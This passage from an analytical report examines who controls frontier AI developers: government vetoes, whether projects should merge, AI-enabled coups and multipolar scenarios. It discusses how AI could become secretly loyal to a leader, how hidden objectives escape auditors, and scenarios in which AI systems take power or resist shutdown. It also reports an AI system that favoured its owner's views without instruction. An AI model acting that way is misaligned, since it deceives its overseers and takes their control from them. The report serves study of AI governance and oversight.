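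China's veto applies earlier in the process but is narrower. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require a company to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures don't cover models that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so they let regulators block the release of a new chatbot but not a training run. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, which, as written, comes close to compelled access.

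Chinese developers differ in their ties to the state. Z.ai has taken money from city government investment funds, while DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. Informal influence is hard to see from outside, so a private developer in China may be less independent than its ownership implies. But no merger of the main Chinese developers had become public by late 2026.

| Test, late 2026 | United States | EU, for models sold there | China |
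|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the computers | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies, many of them American | Private and state-owned companies |
| Sees new models first | Developer, with voluntary early access for the government | Developer | Developer, then regulators before some public launches |
| Can block deployment | Government, which did so in June | Commission, after release | Regulators, for public services in China |
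| Secures the weights | Developer | Developer, under a legal duty | Developer, with an unclear state role |
| Appoints the leadership | Owners or board | Owners or board | Owners or board, with unclear party influence |

Frontier developers in all three places still own or rent their computers and choose their own managers, but a government can block at least some of their releases, so it would be misleading to call them either "private" or "state-controlled".

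### Where scenario authors put the government

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) builds four scenarios around the role of governments and rates each scenario for four kinds of risk. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks current AI development will probably end in catastrophe.

| MIRI scenario | Place on the ladder | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
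|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Private firm to contractor | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Any rung | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Multinational veto without a project | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Light-Touch is close to the world of early 2026. Barnett and Scher don't expect it to last, because they expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. The events of June fit that expectation. In the US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as lower in a national project than in Light-Touch, since fewer people get hold of the systems, but they rate the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as higher. They rate the risk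 of losing control of the AI as equally high in both. These ratings are their own judgements, and they give the lowest ones to the scenario they recommend.

The Threat of Sabotage scenario could involve companies or states, because it is defined mainly by what rival states can do to a project from outside. Its stability depends heavily on how well the weights are secured. Security has to be strong enough to keep the AI from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch progress and interfere. A government that took over a company's security and made it very strong might therefore make this scenario less stable.

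Off Switch and Halt also fits the ladder awkwardly. Governments jointly gain the power to stop frontier development everywhere, and eventually use it, but they don't have to build anything. The ladder combines how much control governments have with how many governments share it, so an author who uses the ladder should name the governments as well as the rung.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some kind of AGI project, which he calls "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. He doesn't think a start-up can be trusted to handle superintelligence. He expects the project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than the Manhattan Project, which its name recalls. AI labs, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily. The venture would be public-private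 by ownership, but the core researchers would move to a secure site under a government chain of command, so the tests on blocking and security point to a national project.

In *AI 2027*, the two rival countries move toward government control of AI at different speeds. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership starts to nationalise AI research. The country's best companies pool their ideas and computing power in a collective led by the fictional DeepCent, at a secure site next to a nuclear power plant. By the end of the year the collective has nearly half of China's AI compute.

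In AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain starts as a contractor to the Department of Defense. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The company and the government later jointly set up the Oversight Committee. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up when employees protest. At that point OpenBrain is a public-private project whose leadership the government can't freely choose. In the slowdown ending, the president makes the trailing American companies hand over most of their compute to OpenBrain, and its share of the world total rises from about 20% to 50%.

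The British scenarios are less specific. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the US government uses "a range of policy levers" to influence what the leading companies do, but it has not yet taken full ownership. The Government Office for Science doesn't say which levers. If they are contracts and reporting duties, the government has one of the weaker forms of control. If they include orders like the one in June, the government holds a veto over the companies, and a British hospital that relies on an American model could suddenly lose it. Take-Off is clearer because it describes a public-private project, in which the government partners with merged companies.

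### Should the leading projects merge?

Aschenbrenner, *AI 2027* and Belfield all describe how several developers could become one. Belfield argues for this because he thinks a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies would be more legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful than projects run by technology giants or single states, and less open to misuse. The partnership would begin with a pilot, expand if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. This sequence would let governments stop before committing hundreds of billions of dollars.

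*Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, which Forethought published in 2024, is more sceptical. It finds the effects of a merger on security and racing unclear, and tentatively opposes one because it would concentrate power. It also argues that effort is better spent making either arrangement work well than pushing for a merger.

Supporters of a merger often start with security. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop organised criminals or dishonest employees from stealing its weights, let alone a capable state. A single project would have fewer sites to protect, and intelligence agencies could help protect them. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of losing a frontier model to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%, compared with 20% for a single, equally secure project. Even if the merged project attracted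 more attacks and its risk rose to 35%, it would be safer than the three together.

But intelligence agencies can help companies that stay separate. If they cut the risk of theft at each of three companies from 20% to 8%, the chance of at least one theft falls to 22%, close to the risk for a single unaided project. Helping three companies takes more staff than helping one, and companies might resist the restrictions. Still, a government can get much of the benefit by setting and enforcing security standards, without changing who owns the companies.

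The argument about racing is stronger, because regulation alone can't easily give competing companies the same benefit. A merger ends the race among the companies that join it. It also pools their computers, which the American companies mostly own or rent privately. Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that the five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If the effective compute behind frontier models grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example converting points into compute, a 3.5-fold increase is worth about six months of progress, which the merged project could spend on safety.

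That is probably an upper estimate, since a merged project could train on many of the chips only by cutting off the customers they serve. The gain would also come only once. The United States already has far more compute than China, so it may not need a merger to stay ahead.

China's response could use up the extra time. If its leaders saw an American national project as an attempt to dominate them, they might merge their own developers, spend more or attack the project. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity can realise AI's benefits only if a global security architecture keeps relations among competing actors stable enough. A merger makes that stability harder to achieve if it looks like preparation for conflict. Supporters can reply that governments negotiate more easily about one project than about five companies, and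 that inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. This seems right if both sides already want an agreement, but if they don't, a single project mainly alarms China more than separate companies would.

Several projects can also check one another's mistakes. When the US government blocked Fable, Anthropic could compare it with rival models and argue that the supposed danger was already widespread. With only one frontier developer, nobody could have made that comparison. AIs with unrelated designs are less likely to collude, so people could use one to check another for deception.

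The same diversity brings more chances of failure. Suppose each project has a 70% chance of building an AI that reliably does what people want. Going from one project to three independent ones raises the chance of at least one reliable AI from 70% to 97%, but it also raises the chance of at least one unreliable AI from 30% to 66%. Three projects are better if a reliable AI can contain an unreliable one, and worse if a single unreliable AI can do irreversible damage. In practice the projects copy one another's methods, so their failures would be less independent and both effects would be smaller.

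In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition among many actors could cause disaster even if no single AI went wrong. In his scenario, companies increasingly hand over their management and production to AI because they would otherwise lose business to competitors that do. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and nobody can slow them down without being overtaken. Over time they use up resources that people need to live, such as clean water and breathable air.

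Critch's story is a good argument against leaving everything to competition, but a weaker one for merging AI developers. The companies that compete in it are spread across the economy, and a thousand manufacturers could fall into the same trap while renting AI from a single national project. That project could refuse to serve them, but a regulator with power over several developers could also order those developers to refuse. Advocates of a multipolar world also hope that AI will make agreements easier by finding partners, negotiating terms and checking compliance. Such tools might help companies escape the trap, but they would do little about a company that gains by staying out of the agreement.

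The hardest disagreement is over democratic authority. One view is that an elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to decide how a country uses superintelligence, and voters can remove it. Private developers can refuse a legitimate public decision, and their owners may want things that most citizens don't. On this view, Anthropic had no right to tell an elected government which lawful uses of AI were off limits.

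But the letter conveying the June directive to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, and a federal judge found that one of the Pentagon's designations was retaliation. The company could contest the designations because it was separate from the government and had its own money and lawyers, as well as other customers. If a national project were building the leading AI, its director could refuse to let it be used for mass surveillance, but the government could replace the director the next day.

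## Who holds power inside the leading developer?

A scenario can name the leading company but leave open who decides what its AI does. It might be the chief executive, the board, a committee that includes government officials, or an engineer who can edit the model's instructions unnoticed. Until now, a leader with outrageous plans has needed help from many people, some of whom would refuse or call a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do those people's work. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power over a country, including an established democracy.

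### How AI could replace a leader's accomplices

The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. No system did so in April 2025, when the argument was published. A company could run many copies of such an AI. Epoch AI has estimated that the largest AI company might have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by 2030, which could do about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If the AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. By the same arithmetic, the chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could run between 14,000 and 140 million copies, so the uncertainty about the brain affects the result far more than the expected growth in chips does.

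Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their jobs rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. An AI workforce would not refuse such an order if its developers made it loyal to one person. Such loyalty could lead to a coup only if an army or government replaced people with AI on a large scale, and the AI kept obeying its leader when he broke the law. Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen without a plot. An army in a hurry buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority.

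If public scrutiny prevents open loyalty of this kind, an AI could still be secretly loyal. Somebody would have to build in the loyalty, testers would have to miss it, and a powerful institution would have to adopt the system. In 2025, building in the loyalty would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. But a chief executive whose AI does the company's research could have the AI do this work. The first secretly loyal generation could then build the same loyalty into the next, and a later generation could eventually control an army's drones.

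Testers can miss a secret loyalty more easily when they are allowed to examine less. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, a team that could only query a model failed to find its hidden objective, while the teams with access to its training data found it. This result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but human researchers had planted the objective, and auditors might do worse against an AI much more capable than their own tools.

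A leader could also have exclusive access to the best AI. For this to matter, the leader's AI must be far more capable than everyone else's. It doesn't require robot armies or AI in government, but the leader still has to turn the AI's advice and software into control over people or weapons. Many employees at AI companies can use the newest models with few safety restrictions, months before the public gets a more restricted version. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably limit their employees' access too. A chief executive could claim an exemption, and once AI does the research, employees will no longer need access for their work.

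Such a gap could open quickly. Davidson puts a 40% chance on the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research bringing as much software progress as three years at recent rates. If the staff lost access at the start of those months, they could end up three years behind their managers.

These dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI openly obeys only him can use it to make later systems secretly loyal to him, and exclusive access to better AI makes that loyalty harder for others to detect. The danger is significantly greater when there is only one frontier project, because no outsider has the expertise to audit it and the army has no other supplier. But some danger remains when several companies are equally capable, because a few people still run each one.

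### What might stop them

Among other safeguards, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or build a secret loyalty into an AI system. They also propose that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy their AI from more than one developer. Developers can train their models to follow such rules and write them into their contracts with governments.

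Technical measures then have to enforce the rules. Auditors need the training data and code as well as the model. Developers should log how staff use the most capable systems, have several people review changes and divide the stages of training among different teams. Unusually, the security measures have to work even against the most senior executives, who normally direct the security team.

The remaining safeguards spread power among more people. Staff, auditors and legislators should know what the best internal models can do, and several of these groups should have access to comparable AI. A dangerous capability is riskiest when only one person has it, because several people with access can watch one another. But if everybody has it, terrorists do too. The three would therefore widely share AI that gives strategic advice, but restrict military AI and have several government bodies oversee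 it.

Many of these safeguards slow down research, and a powerful leader could remove some of them on the way to seizing power. The three reply that a company can't change a law by itself, and a government can't rewrite its supplier's terms. They also think many plotters would only consider a coup once it looked easy. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many leaders are like this, and the three don't say how common would-be plotters are.

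### Five questions about inside control

A scenario author can describe control inside a developer by answering five questions. Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have the same model, the same number of chips and the same lead over their rivals, but different answers:

| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| How many people can change the model's instructions or training? | Four, each acting alone | 200, but each change needs a reviewer from another team |
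| How many must agree to a major internal use? | One, the chief executive | Three, including a director from outside the company |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | Nobody, since he holds most of the votes | A board that he doesn't appoint |
| Who outside can see what is happening? | Nobody before a release | Independent evaluators with access to the logs |
| Can staff refuse? | Yes, but AI can do their work | Yes, and the company still needs them |

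Fewer people can change the model at Alder than at Birch, but the risk of abuse can still be higher at Alder because its people can act alone. Suppose each person with that power has a one-in-a-thousand chance of abusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of Alder's four people does so is 0.4%. For Birch's 200 people, it would be 18% if they could also act alone. But if each change at Birch needs approval from a randomly assigned reviewer, who is equally unlikely to go along with an abuse, the chance falls to about 0.02%. An author should therefore state how many people can act alone as well as how many have access.

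That calculation treats the reviewers as independent. If the chief executive chooses them, or can dismiss anyone who objects, three signatures may be worth little more than one. The third question therefore affects the answers to the others.

Suppose each chief executive wants the version sold to the government to secretly favour him. At Alder he can make the change himself, and no outsider will see it. At Birch he needs a reviewer's consent and two more signatures, and the evaluators can read the logs. He could try to replace everyone who could stop him, but the board would probably notice and could dismiss him before he finished.

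Suppose an engineer discovers at night that the model is attacking another company's computers. Alder's chief executive can switch it off in minutes. Birch would lose time if it needed three signatures to stop the model. It should therefore require several people to approve a major use but let any one of them stop it.

The answer to the last question is the most likely to change. Staff can block a bad order only while the company needs them, and a company that automates its research may stop needing them within a single scenario. An author who codes a developer as Birch in 2027 may need to recheck it for 2029, because it could have become Alder even if nobody has changed its rules.

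### A committee, an AI coalition and three firms

Three published stories treat inside control quite differently:

| Question | *AI 2027* | The AGI Coup | Silicon Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the model? | Staff, then increasingly AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who agrees to a major use? | The Oversight Committee | People give up decisions to AI | Each company acts as one |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The White House considers it | Not stated | Not stated |
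| Who outside can see? | Officials, and the public after a leak | Not stated | Congress holds hearings |
| Do staff refuse? | They leak and protest | Not stated | Not stated |

*AI 2027* is the most specific about who holds this power. A leak to the press about OpenBrain's misbehaving AI leads to an Oversight Committee of about ten managers and officials. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps using the AI, the Committee votes for this by six to four, so two members switching sides would have reversed the decision. The outcome therefore depends on who sits on the Committee, and a scenario that described only OpenBrain's lead would omit this.

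In the slowdown ending, humans keep control of superintelligence, but only a few senior managers and officials hold that control. They use their power fairly well, though nothing in the Committee's design ensures this. The Committee can stop one member from acting alone, but not a majority from acting together against everyone else. The public has no seat on it, and by then OpenBrain hardly needs the staff whose leak and protests mattered earlier.

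In The AGI Coup, people lose control to AI systems without any human plotting a takeover. Pavel and colleagues assume that the systems develop their own goals and that people don't supervise them well enough. People checking a machine tend to defer to it, especially when they have to decide quickly. In this scenario, companies and armies let AI make more and more decisions until they depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Requiring three people to approve each major use would help only if all three still made up their own minds.

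*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025) gives the full text of CFG's Silicon Blackmail story. By mid-2027, three American companies have about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, the companies jointly warn that they may reduce their service or leave. European employers say they could lose millions of jobs, and after months of talks the EU weakens the rules. In 2028 the companies threaten several US states that want to audit AI used in hiring and lending, and promise to expand in states with looser rules. Elections continue, but by 2029 politicians avoid laws the companies dislike.

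The companies in this story get their power from their customers' dependence on them, without needing a loyal AI or a secret plan, and many of their executives sincerely think the rules would do harm. Stronger internal oversight might not change the outcome, since an independent board could also approve a threat that protects profits. Competition would help more, but the three existing suppliers act together. Any one of them could win the whole European market by breaking with the others, and the story doesn't explain why none does.

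### When people seize power and when AI does

*AI 2027* and The AGI Coup are partly about AI that escapes human control, while Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on AI that does exactly what a few people want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it as separate challenges. Mengesha and colleagues also classified them separately but judged governments similarly unprepared for both. In their small pilot, existing institutions seemed better able to respond to biological and cyber crises without special preparation.

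Safeguards against an AI seizing power can make it easier for a person to do so, and vice versa. An AI that always obeys its developer's chief executive is less likely to seize power for itself, but it would also help an executive who wanted to seize power. An AI that refuses orders it considers illegitimate is a check on the executive, but it could also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. Developers may be able to avoid this tradeoff by letting the AI decline to help with an order but never letting it resist correction, though they would still have to decide whose corrections it must accept.

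Some safeguards work against both insiders who misuse AI and AI systems that develop harmful goals of their own. A secret loyalty that an executive plants in an AI and a hidden goal that develops by accident look much the same to an auditor, so the same tests might catch either. Reviewers and outside evaluators can also notice misbehavior by either a manager or an AI.

A human coup can also lead to an AI takeover. A plotter can't ask many colleagues to supervise the AI, because they might expose the plot, so he has to trust the AI more than an honest manager would. Davidson and colleagues think that a coup with deceptive AI might succeed until the AI took power from the plotter. The author of a scenario should therefore say who is in charge at the end as well as who started the coup.

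### AI that only the company uses

Outsiders usually study a model when its developer releases it, but the dangers above can arise earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines companies that keep their best AI for internal use. If the AI speeds up a company's research, the public may see steady progress while the company pulls far ahead. Meanwhile, the company could lose control of its AI, or gain enough power to threaten democratic government, without anyone outside knowing. The report recommends rules on who may use which internal system for what purpose, a body to oversee that use, and reporting to the government.

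In 2025, Davidson and colleagues noted that developers had no duty to publish what their internal models could do. A California law that took effect in January 2026 narrowed this gap a little. It requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. But the company still makes the assessments, so a chief executive can keep a model out of the summaries by hiding it from the company's risk team.

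METR's study of Anthropic's unreleased models is the best example so far of outsiders seeing more of what happens inside a developer. Anthropic's redactions kept much of the evidence from the public, but one independent reader of the full version may be enough to uncover a coup plot, if that reader can say whether the redactions hide anything alarming.

### What the rules say and what happened

Formal control of OpenAI differed from actual control in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that governed the company dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do so, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had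 removed him left the board.

On paper, OpenAI resembled Birch, with a board that could dismiss the chief executive, but in practice the staff and a supplier overruled the board. Some see this as a failure of oversight, and others as a successful check on a board that had misjudged its own company. The staff won because OpenAI couldn't continue without them. If AI had been doing the research, the board might have ignored their letter, and whoever controlled the computers could have won.

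In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt a model's release. The nonprofit's board still has the formal power it had in 2023, but it would probably face the same pressure if it used that power against the wishes of staff and investors.

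Anthropic gives some of this power to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and under the original plan would eventually elect a majority, so investors can't simply install a board that ignores safety. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust would probably withstand pressure from one impatient investor but have little defense if nearly all of them acted together.

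At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders combined. He owns between 13% and 14% of the shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each and most others carry one, so he holds about 61% of the votes. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in early 2026, because he is its chief executive and controlling shareholder. Directors at these companies can advise or resign, but they can't remove a founder who wants to stay.

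Two incidents at xAI illustrate the first of the five questions. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. Two months later, users found that a new version of Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should side with its company. A model can therefore come to favour its owner's views without being told to, although looking up someone's posts is very different from helping him seize power.

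### The promises of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see internal models long before the public does. How much they can prevent depends on terms the promises leave open, such as whether the company can dismiss them and whom they may tell if they find something alarming.

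The White House accord goes further on paper, with its internal controls, external auditors and board committees. Taken together, the promises would change the answers to some of the five questions but not others:

| Promise | What it could change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Who outside can see | Who can stop a use |
| External auditor | Who outside can see | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
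| Internal controls | Who can change a model, and how many must agree | Who can rewrite the controls |
| Board committee | Who must agree, if it can block a use | Who elects the board |

The same committee would have different powers at different companies. At Anthropic, directors elected by the trust could support it against the chief executive. At Meta, which also signed, the founder can replace directors who oppose him. None of the promises protects staff who refuse an order or guarantees that the company will still need them.

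### Could a chief executive really take over?

A sceptic could reply that AI companies depend too much on others for a chief executive to seize power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a few cloud companies could cut off a rebellious chief executive. Courts can freeze a company's money, and the police can arrest its managers. In June, Anthropic took two models offline in response to a single government directive. No chief executive commands an army, and coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to the constitution.

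This is a good argument against a sudden coup by a company with today's AI. It is weaker against a secret coup, because suppliers and courts can't act on what they don't know about. It also assumes that the people who would have to act don't rely on the same company's AI for advice or defence. Some companies also depend less on suppliers than others. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so no outside compute provider could shut it down, although it still needs electricity and new chips.

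Another objection is that making AI loyal to a plotter is as hard as making it safe. A chief executive who can't keep a model within the limits of a test, as happened at OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, would be unwise to rely on it in a coup. However, if developers solve this problem, they will also remove an obstacle for plotters.

Silicon Blackmail depends on customers having no alternative. The story assumes that open-weight models face strict limits, but in 2026 the best of them were about four months behind. If that remained true, a European government could answer a threat by switching to a slightly older model on computers in Europe. The switch would be expensive and disruptive, but far less so than losing AI altogether. The companies' threats would be more credible if the gap had grown to several years.

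Relying on the state for protection is also risky, because Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup. A president who can see every internal model and dismiss every chief executive is well placed to stage a coup as well as to stop a company from staging one. They therefore want the legislature, including members of all major parties, to receive the same information as the executive, and they want companies to be able to veto dangerous government uses of their AI.

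## What does the split between unipolar and multipolar hide?

Scenario authors often use just two words, "unipolar" and "multipolar", to describe who holds leading AI. Neither word covers who can overrule a developer from outside or from within. The two words also leave out many distributions of capability that authors have written about, and some that partly exist already.

### Between one leader and many

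In Transformation Economy, a scenario from the UK's Government Office for Science, most users rely on two American companies. That makes it multipolar, a label it shares with a world of ten equal developers, which would work quite differently. Two companies that want to pause together have to trust only each other, while a pause among ten requires trust across 45 pairs. If one of the two went bankrupt, the survivor would have close to a monopoly, whereas the customers of one bankrupt developer among ten would still have nine alternatives. Such a bankruptcy is plausible in Transformation Economy, where other competitors have already collapsed or retreated into niche products.

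Two states can also lead together. Pavel and colleagues mention an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries all gain power over the rest of the world. They count it under two of their four outcomes rather than as a separate one, because such a gain tends to favour one side. An American strategist may care mainly about which side that is, but a Brazilian official would face two much stronger superpowers either way.

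A single leader with close followers is even harder to label. In Decentralised Mayhem, an ending by Özcan and colleagues, the fictional company FrontierAI trains an agent that works reliably for much longer than earlier ones. Rivals hire away its researchers, and four months later OmniAI, which publishes its models' weights, has an agent about as good. Outsiders soon remove OmniAI's safeguards, and uncensored copies spread online. A regulator that watched only FrontierAI would have missed OmniAI's agent and the copies made from it.

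It is also unclear how much being first is worth. Pavel and colleagues think a fast follower might get the benefits of AI anyway, unless it lacks the computing power to catch up.

Several companies can be equally capable and still act as one. The three companies in Silicon Blackmail compete for customers but threaten governments together, so a regulator has to face all three at once even though a hospital can choose among them. A treaty can have a similar effect. In Licensed Utopia, another ending by Özcan and colleagues, the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries let a few licensed companies develop AI up to a capability limit, which the members review every year and can raise only by a supermajority. If that means two-thirds, slightly more than a third of the members could block an increase. The licensed companies may be equally capable mainly because the treaty stops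 any of them from going further, in which case one could quickly pull ahead if the treaty collapsed.

A scenario's label can also depend on whether one counts states or companies. In *AI 2027*, several American companies face a single Chinese collective. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, treats AGI as a competition between two actors, the United States and China. But the two sides of such a contest can be organized differently. China's leaders could halt the collective in *AI 2027* with one order, whereas an American president would need power over every company near the frontier. The United States would still have other developers if one failed, however.

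In late 2026, China is only partly a single actor. The Government Office for Science calls DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot "effectively public-private partnerships". If that is right, China is closer to being one actor than one would think from its list of companies. But those companies release competing models and have not merged, so an author who treats China as a single developer is making a prediction.

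Finally, different developers can lead in different fields. In Take-off, a storyline by Özcan and colleagues (unrelated to the British scenario of the same name), the American company FrontierAI publishes an open-weight agent in late 2027. Two days later, the Chinese company UnboundAI publishes models that are better at formal work such as software engineering but worse at general reasoning and at acting on their own. FrontierAI's published agent is five months behind its internal systems, so the company may secretly lead in both areas. If it doesn't, which company leads depends on the task. An army looking for flaws in an enemy's software would prefer UnboundAI's models, while a company that wants AI to run a department would prefer FrontierAI's agent.

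### Many developers, few chip makers

Models are the top layer of the industry. Developers need chips, and different, sometimes far fewer, companies own, design and manufacture them. The last column of the table gives the effective number of equal-sized actors, as in the earlier count of developers.

| Layer | Largest known share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 28% of the compute of five American developers | 4.5 |
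| Owners of AI chips, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% of the world total | At most about 9 |
| Designers of graphics processors, 2025 | Nvidia, 92% | About 1.2 |
| Chip manufacturers, 2023 | TSMC of Taiwan, over 70% | At most 2 |

The top two rows come from Epoch AI's estimates. The figure of 9 assumes that the other four hyperscalers have equal shares, so the true number is probably lower. The shares for Nvidia and TSMC come from the Government Office for Science. Nvidia's is a share of graphics processors, a category that includes chips for gaming computers and leaves out the AI chips that Google designs for itself. TSMC's share rests on a source from 2023. The difference between the layers would still be large even if these figures are off by a fair amount, so a world can be multipolar in models and close to unipolar in the chips they run on.

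A dominant chip supplier can decide which AI developers grow, without building models itself. It doesn't control them in the way a government or a chief executive might, because the chips it has already sold keep working. But suppose three developers have equal computing power, and two of them quadruple theirs in a year while the third can't buy new chips. The third keeps all its chips but ends the year with a quarter as much computing power as each of the others, leaving two leading developers instead of three.

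Governments can use the same dependence, but seldom alone. Pavel and colleagues note that the United States doesn't control the whole semiconductor supply chain, so it needs its allies' help to keep chips from its adversaries. In Arms Race, a storyline by Özcan and colleagues, Washington bars European companies from selling chip-making equipment or even spare parts to China without warning the EU, and a diplomatic crisis follows. An author who records only America's lead over China would leave out the Europeans, whose cooperation helps to maintain it.

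A disaster at a shared supplier would affect every developer at once. The Government Office for Science suggests that disruption in a strategically important region could slow AI progress and narrow the gap between leaders and followers. This seems likely, because if nobody can buy chips, the leader's hardware advantage stays the same while its methods continue to leak to followers. But followers with little hardware might be unable to use those methods, and then the gap would last.

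### Four scenarios recoded

The four components (number, margin, outside control and inside control) make it possible to list scenarios from different sets in one table. Two of the scenarios below come from RAND's grid.

| Scenario | Number | Margin | Outside control | Inside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation Economy, 2030 | Two American companies | Between the two: not stated. Open-weight models: about 18 months behind | US government has unnamed "policy levers" but not full ownership | Not stated |
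| Big AI, mid-2027 | Three American companies | Between the three: not stated. Europe: 12–18 months behind | Private companies that governments can regulate | Not stated |
| Cold War 2 | Two countries. Developers: not specified in the grid | United States and China about level | Not specified in the grid | Not specified in the grid |
| The New '90s | One country with several companies | More than a year | US government directs the companies | Not specified in the grid |

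The capability gaps between the leading companies are surprisingly hard to determine. Big AI gives the three companies' market share, but one of them could have a much better model and lose customers by charging too much for it. Özcan and colleagues describe the companies as "neck-and-neck" in 2025, with two more close behind. After a series of mergers, three dominate, and they care more about keeping users engaged than about capability. Özcan and colleagues don't specify how far apart the three are at that point.

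Big AI and Cold War 2 would both count as multipolar, since neither has a single leading developer. But all three companies in Big AI are American, so one government has legal authority over the whole frontier. It could order a halt if it were willing to accept the economic damage. In Cold War 2, no government has authority over both countries, so a halt would need an agreement between two rivals that are also in dispute over Taiwan. Each would want proof that the other had stopped.

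Transformation Economy and The New '90s also share a label if one counts countries, because the United States leads in both. In The New '90s the government directs the companies, so the president can probably stop them with an order. In Transformation Economy he may have to find a legal basis first, and the companies could take him to court. The two companies there could also agree to stop without him. How many people would have to agree depends on how each company makes decisions, which the empty column would show. If both were run like the invented company Alder, whose chief executive decides alone, two people would be enough. If both were run like Birch, each would need more signatures, including one from outside the company.

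Short summaries lose even more detail. An article on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes Cold War 2 as a case of "decentralized AGI development" that could strengthen America's rivals, especially China. The scenario begins with two great powers at the forefront of AI, and officials in each government would have one main rival to negotiate with. Someone who read only the article's description might picture dozens of developers in many countries.

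The four components also don't capture whether the leading companies act together. Big AI has two endings. In Silicon Blackmail, the three companies use their customers' dependence to defeat regulation, while in The Agent Economy, the main trouble is unemployment and inequality. The same companies lead in both endings, and nothing in the table distinguishes them. An author who cares about collusion has to add a note about it.

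### Two roads to one project

"Unipolar" and "multipolar" usually describe where a scenario ends up. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) criticise forecasters for building scenarios around the first AGI, as though the history of AI would culminate in one decisive actor. They focus on teams of diverse AI agents, which they expect to make more discoveries than a single superintelligence, but their criticism also applies to scenarios about developers, in which the leader may change after the first AGI as well as before it.

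Özcan and colleagues chart their five storylines by speed and concentration, giving each a single position on axes that they admit are not precisely defined. This hides the several changes of configuration within the Arms Race storyline, and either of its endings could follow from the same position.

Suppose that three private American companies are level in 2027, and that by 2030 the only developer at the frontier is an American government project with a year's lead. There are at least two ways to get there:

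| Year | One company pulls ahead | The government merges equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Three American companies are level | Three American companies are level |
| 2028 | A breakthrough puts one ten months ahead | China steals a model and draws level |
| 2029 | The government nationalises the leader | The government merges the three, and the merged project is level with China's |
| 2030 | One government project, a year ahead | One government project, a year ahead |

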